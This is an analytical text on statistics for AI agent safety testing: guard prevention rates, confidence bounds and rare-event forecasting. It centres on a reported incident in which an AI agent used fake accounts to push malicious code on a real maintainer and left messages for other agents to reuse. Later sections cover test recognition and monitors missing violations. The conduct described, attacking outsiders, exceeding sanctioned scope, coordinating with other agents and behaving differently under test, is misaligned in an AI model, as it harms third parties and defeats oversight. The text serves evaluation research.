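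In driving simulations with the same kind of monitor, the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The monitor gave its longest advance warning of a collision, 38.7 seconds, at the 0.7 threshold, but because it also raised an alarm on every safe drive, a driver could not use the alarm to tell whether a collision was likely.

Some guards have the opposite problem and change very little. *OSGuard* (2026) reports that a guard for agents operating a desktop computer reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% and left safe completions at 62.2%. The remaining 4.4% of guarded runs ended after repeated retries. These percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, in which unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. That is a prevention rate of 12%, but a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

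### How a 100% prevention rate became 0.95

Other people may use published prevention rates in their own safety calculations. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports a well-known one. The paper introduces a language for writing rules that a program checks before an agent acts. One rule lets a household robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, such as houseplants.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated robot with tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on which of ten hazard categories they belonged to. With the rules, it carried out none. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that AgentSpec "eliminates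 all hazardous actions" in these tasks.

The results table doesn't include group sizes or intervals. Several of the unguarded percentages, such as 15% and 35%, require at least 20 tasks in the group. With no violations in 20 tasks, the upper bound on the violation rate is 13.9%. Elsewhere the paper mentions 250 risky cases, and no violations in all 250 would lower the bound to 1.2%. The unguarded robot also had no liquid-spill hazards, so the guard had none to prevent in that group.

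The researchers wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result mainly shows that rules can cover hazards known to the people writing them. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a tenth of the cases, then tested those rules on the rest. They report that these rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but they also call that figure precision and give a recall of 70.96%. If recall has its usual meaning here, the share of hazards caught, the rules missed 29% of them. The hand-written rules also lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

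*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) uses the AgentSpec result in a worked example about a care robot. The robot has three layers of protection. The first checks its plan against the user's wishes and the rules, the second checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and the third controls its movements. The calculation in the example requires the probability that each layer works correctly.

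For the first layer, Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec's "100% hazard prevention rate" along with less perfect results from other tests, and choose 0.95. They assign 0.90 and 0.92 to the other two. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three probabilities, the chance that all the layers work is at least

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2 = 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77,$$

however their failures overlap. If each layer also makes the next one's work easier, so that the second and third succeed with probabilities 0.94 and 0.96 after the earlier layers have succeeded, the result is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$.

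AgentSpec's sampling uncertainty does not enter this calculation. The reduction from 1 to 0.95 is a judgement that allows for vague instructions, unclear policies and deliberate attacks, and it has no connection to the number of tasks in the test. Other readings of the same AgentSpec paper would give quite different results:

| Evidence for the first layer | Value used | Guaranteed minimum | With the layers helping each other |
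|---|---|---|---|
| Bensalem and colleagues' choice | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Lower bound from 250 clean tasks | 0.988 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Lower bound from 20 clean tasks | 0.861 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Recall of the rules written by o1 | 0.710 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Bensalem and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and say the example does not certify a real robot. They discuss at length why such probabilities are hard to estimate for language-model agents, and they warn that a four-point error in one input passes directly into the result. They also note that a layer could satisfy their safety measure by blocking every action. Still, a reader who sees only the 0.95 can't tell that it came partly from a table without sample sizes, or that the rules made the robot slightly worse at safe tasks.

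The prevention rate also depends heavily on the test. The simple guard that stopped only three of Kekatos and colleagues' nine attacks was their own imitation of AgentSpec. Their attacks spread a violation over several calls, and rules that check single calls are badly suited to catching such violations.

There is a mismatch of units as well. A prevention rate is a share of would-be violations, whereas the care-robot calculation needs the share of all plans that are safe after the check. If a fraction $h$ of plans would cause a hazard and the guard misses a fraction $m$ of those, the probability it needs is

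$$p_1 = 1 - hm.$$

A guard that misses 14% of hazards gives 0.986 if one plan in ten is hazardous and 0.86 if every plan is. AgentSpec's test can help estimate $m$, but $h$ depends on what people ask the care robot to do, and a benchmark of chosen hazards can't measure it.

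## Rare misconduct by language models: one incident, many replays and a much larger deployment

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A violation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent tests, but it would happen about 100 times in a million uses.

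By the zero-event bound, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with as many as 3,000 violations in a million uses. Lowering that number to 100 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one takes 3 million. That many tests may be feasible for short questions, but not for an agent that works on a single task for hours.

### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems. They had been running agents that had to break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, and the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour were off.

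In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5. The intervals below are two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

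| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The five other models had about nine runs each, so any one of them could have a true rate of up to 28%.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs might have stayed within the rules if the first agent had left nothing behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

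AISI also counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so counting runs is safer than counting actions, as it was for the robot arms and the negotiating agents.

### Replaying the worst run

In October, AISI (2026) published a summary of its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report is by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulated character, which is how it had described the maintainer at the time. The replays worked as follows:

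1. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary from the worst run, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
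3. A model received the summary and continued the task for up to 50 turns. A second language model invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, the researchers gave a model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

The researchers ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. A replay counted as a continued attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

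With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays. The report gives no intervals, but the one-sided 95% lower bound on the continuation rate is 89%. When an explicit instruction not to attack was added to the summary, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays, with a two-sided interval from 3% to 31%. Yet after only about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its answers did not reliably predict its actions, as with the agents that refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway.

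Across ten models, 42% of the replays continued the attack. That average describes none of the models well, because Mythos 5 had the highest rate and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in 225 replays. The upper bound on Opus 5.5's rate is 1.3%, but all 225 replays came from one situation described in nine ways, so they provide little evidence about how it would act in a different situation.

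### How often does the situation arise?

For a violation that happens only in a certain kind of situation, the rate in use is a product:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{situation}).$$

The replays estimate only the second factor, how often Mythos 5 attacks once it is in such a situation. Suppose it always does. A million tasks would then produce one attack on average if one task in a million leads to the situation, and 10,000 if one in a hundred does. The replays cannot distinguish these cases, because the researchers put the model into the situation every time.

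A replay also begins after the model has already made several bad choices. By the end of the summary, the agent had created an account under a false identity and contacted the maintainer. Of the 43 original runs of Mythos 5, 34 involved no unsanctioned action, but nearly every replay from the late starting point ended in an attack. For the other models, the replays measure whether they will continue an attack that Mythos 5 began, and some of those models might never have begun one. In another test by AISI, Mythos Preview never started to sabotage safety research on its own, but it continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

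To estimate the first factor, someone has to search records of ordinary operation. Anthropic has done a similar search of its own test and training records, which revealed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search and a much wider one, which followed after a fourth incident turned up in records that the first had missed:

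| Records searched | Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests in which the model might have had internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| A much wider set, including training runs and tests unrelated to security | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider search added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such an incident was very unlikely or impossible. Neither rate measures how often these incidents happen when customers use the models. All four incidents occurred in security tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. The counts therefore depend on how often that mistake happened as well as on how the models behaved.

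The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search works, but its designers knew what those four looked like, and a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### A hundred written scenarios

To go beyond a single situation, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios resembling the incident for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each, the agent has a difficult security task, a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access that seems to be on by accident. As in the replays, another language model simulates everything the agent interacts with.

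Järviniemi and colleagues ran these scenarios on eight models, two to five times each, and counted the runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table adds two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, calculated from the published percentages. The first interval treats all runs as independent. The second assumes that runs of the same scenario always have the same outcome, which leaves only 100 independent trials.

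| Model | Runs | Delivery attempted | Interval, independent runs | Interval, 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% | 50% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27% to 38% | 24% to 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% | 4% to 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% | 3% to 14% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.0% to 4.3% |
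| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 3.7% |

The large differences between models appear with both ways of counting. Mythos 5 was far more likely to attack than its successor, Mythos 5.1, and the July attack was not a fluke limited to one transcript.

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. In runs without an attack, Opus 5.5's written reasoning mainly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account. Like the robot arm that seldom reached the microwave, GPT-5.5 may have a low violation rate because it rarely got far enough to commit a violation. The 8% for Opus 4.8 has a similar weakness, since 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit and stopped early.

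These percentages do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The instructions for writing the scenarios described which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the set to match the operational profile. Small details of a scenario also strongly affect the results. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the task in ten of the scenarios, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

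The simulated operator also matters. In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. A real operator might have refused or might not have been watching.

### Choosing scenarios because they went wrong

Souly and colleagues chose those ten scenarios because they produced the most unsanctioned behaviour in early testing. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 52% of later runs on them, compared with 29% over the whole set in the same report. (The 32% in the table comes from the later report.) The 52% is a fair estimate for the ten scenarios, which are a sensible place to test a remedy, but it is far too high as an estimate for all 100.

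A second error is to use the same runs both to choose scenarios and to estimate their violation rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a violation in each of 100 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario five times. By luck alone, the ten scenarios with the most violations will show a rate of about 53%, although they are no different from the other 90. Running those ten again would give a rate of about 20%. Souly and colleagues avoided this error by rerunning their ten scenarios after choosing them.

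The replays of the July incident are also fresh runs, but of a situation that AISI selected because it went wrong. To see what such replays can reveal, imagine that a laboratory tries 10,000 different situations once each and sees ten violations. Two very different models could produce that result:

| | Overall rate | Violation rate when the ten failures are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
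| Ten situations always end in a violation, the others never | 0.1% | 100% |

The replays help a developer find a cause because they distinguish bad luck from a dangerous situation. But the 100% overstates the model's violation rate by a factor of 1,000. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, which puts it close to the second row, at least from the point where the replays begin.

### Safe once and safe every time

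Most situations probably lie between those two extremes, so the same prompt leads to a violation only some of the time. Jones and colleagues found that a model that usually refuses a prompt can still give useful instructions for something harmful over repeated tries.

A test with one try per prompt can miss many prompts that would lead to a violation on repeated tries. Suppose a tester runs 500 prompts once each and 15 of them, or 3%, end in a violation. If those 15 prompts always fail and the others never do, five tries per prompt will still show violations on only 3% of the prompts. If every prompt instead has an independent 3% chance of a violation on each try, about 14% of them will have at least one violation in five tries, and about 46% in 20.

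The share of prompts that can lead to a violation may therefore be several times the share that did so in the test, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Each prompt has its own probability of producing a violation. An ordinary test records only whether a violation happened, but Jones and colleagues measure the probability itself. Even if 1,000 prompts all produce clean answers, a few may have had a relatively high probability of a violation, and the tester can use these to estimate roughly how high the probability will be for the worst prompt in a million.

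For short outputs, the tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. This method can measure probabilities as low as one in a million without generating a million answers. For other behaviour, the tester has to run each prompt many times and count how often it occurs.

The next step is to turn each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

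$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ prompts is roughly the one that a share $1/n$ of all prompts would exceed. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives its score and its probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$, which does not follow from its previous line.)

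Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of $p_n$ by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. For brevity, the line in this example goes through only these two points, which gives $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$.

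| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the same line describes all the prompts, a million uses with one answer each would produce slightly more than one violation on average. An ordinary test of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no violations, and its upper bound would be 3,000 violations in a million uses. The forecast is far more precise, but its precision depends on the line continuing.

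Jones and colleagues checked the assumption on several Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated prompts for each behaviour. They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from the larger sets. Their "simpler method" fits one bell-shaped curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ten. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors.

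| Quantity forecast | Typical error | With the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt, dangerous instructions | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger level, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one violation, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | factor of 11 | factor of 13,000 |

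The last row concerns multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For the first row, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These errors are large compared with those in the earlier cases, but a developer can still use a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 20 to judge whether to expect one violation or a thousand in a million uses.

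The forecast can go wrong in several ways:

- **The ten prompts may be unlucky.** If the worst prompt in the example had a probability of $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340. The method gives no interval to warn of this.
- **The test may not reach the dangerous prompts.** Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always causes a violation. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, and the other prompts give no hint of it, just as 1,460 ordinary days gave no hint of the bug on 29 February. In a million uses, that phrase would cause ten violations.
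- **Users may differ from the test.** The experiments drew test prompts and later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts after a refusal, and a new product attracts new requests.
- **The extrapolation may go too far.** Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it there.

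Agents are even harder to test, because the tester cannot read the probability of a 50-turn attack from a list of word probabilities and has to repeat whole runs. Twenty-five clean replays of one situation are compatible with a probability of up to 11%, so they are too few to distinguish between the small probabilities needed for the fitted line.

### Models that recognise a test

The forecasts and bounds so far assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in a test. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and this suspicion can distort the measured violation rate in either direction. The rate may be too high if a model attacks more freely because it thinks the situation is simulated, or too low if it behaves better because it realises it is being checked.

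Both patterns appear in the 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others, so Astra's 32% attack rate may be too high. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which hardly ever attacked, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5's clean record in the replays of the incident may also be partly because it suspected a test more often.

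The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 may therefore reflect better training, recognition of the test, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much each contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

Running more trials would not settle the question. Suppose that a model recognises a share $s$ of tests, and that its violation rate is $r_1$ when it recognises a test and $r_2$ when it does not. As the number of trials grows, the measured rate approaches

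$$s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2,$$

while the rate in use, where there is no test to recognise, is $r_2$. With $s = 95\%$, $r_1 = 0$ and $r_2 = 2\%$, the measured rate settles at 0.1%. A million trials would give a very narrow interval around 0.1% and miss the true 2% by a factor of 20. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero forever.

Counting only the runs in which the model did not recognise the test would be safer, but it can leave few trials. If a model recognises the test in 270 of 300 clean runs, using only the other 30 raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 9.5%. It is also hard to tell when a model has recognised the test. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test of its conduct while working, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. Either it had often noticed without writing so, or the question suggested the idea.

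Another reason not to discard runs in which a model calls its surroundings simulated is that doing so would have removed the most serious violation from the count. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated often relied on invalid reasons, such as the presence of a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

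Changing what the model believes gives better evidence than repeating the test. The 16 clarifications tested the simulation explanation this way. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was not real, telling it the truth should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. A similar experiment on test recognition would run matched versions of each scenario, with and without the details that reveal it is a test. If attacks by Opus 5.5 stayed at zero as its suspicion fell, better training would be the more likely explanation.

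More realistic simulations help with this. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for producing details it tended to get wrong, and let it go back and correct mistakes the agent noticed. GPT-6 Astra remained suspicious, sometimes for mistaken reasons. It once rejected a 64-character code as fake because it miscounted the characters as 63.

Records of real use avoid the problem more directly, since no test is taking place. A developer can count violations in them if its monitors detect violations even when the model's reasoning describes them as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because of such reasoning. A monitor that also checks which outside systems an agent contacted, as AISI's security team did in July, does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.
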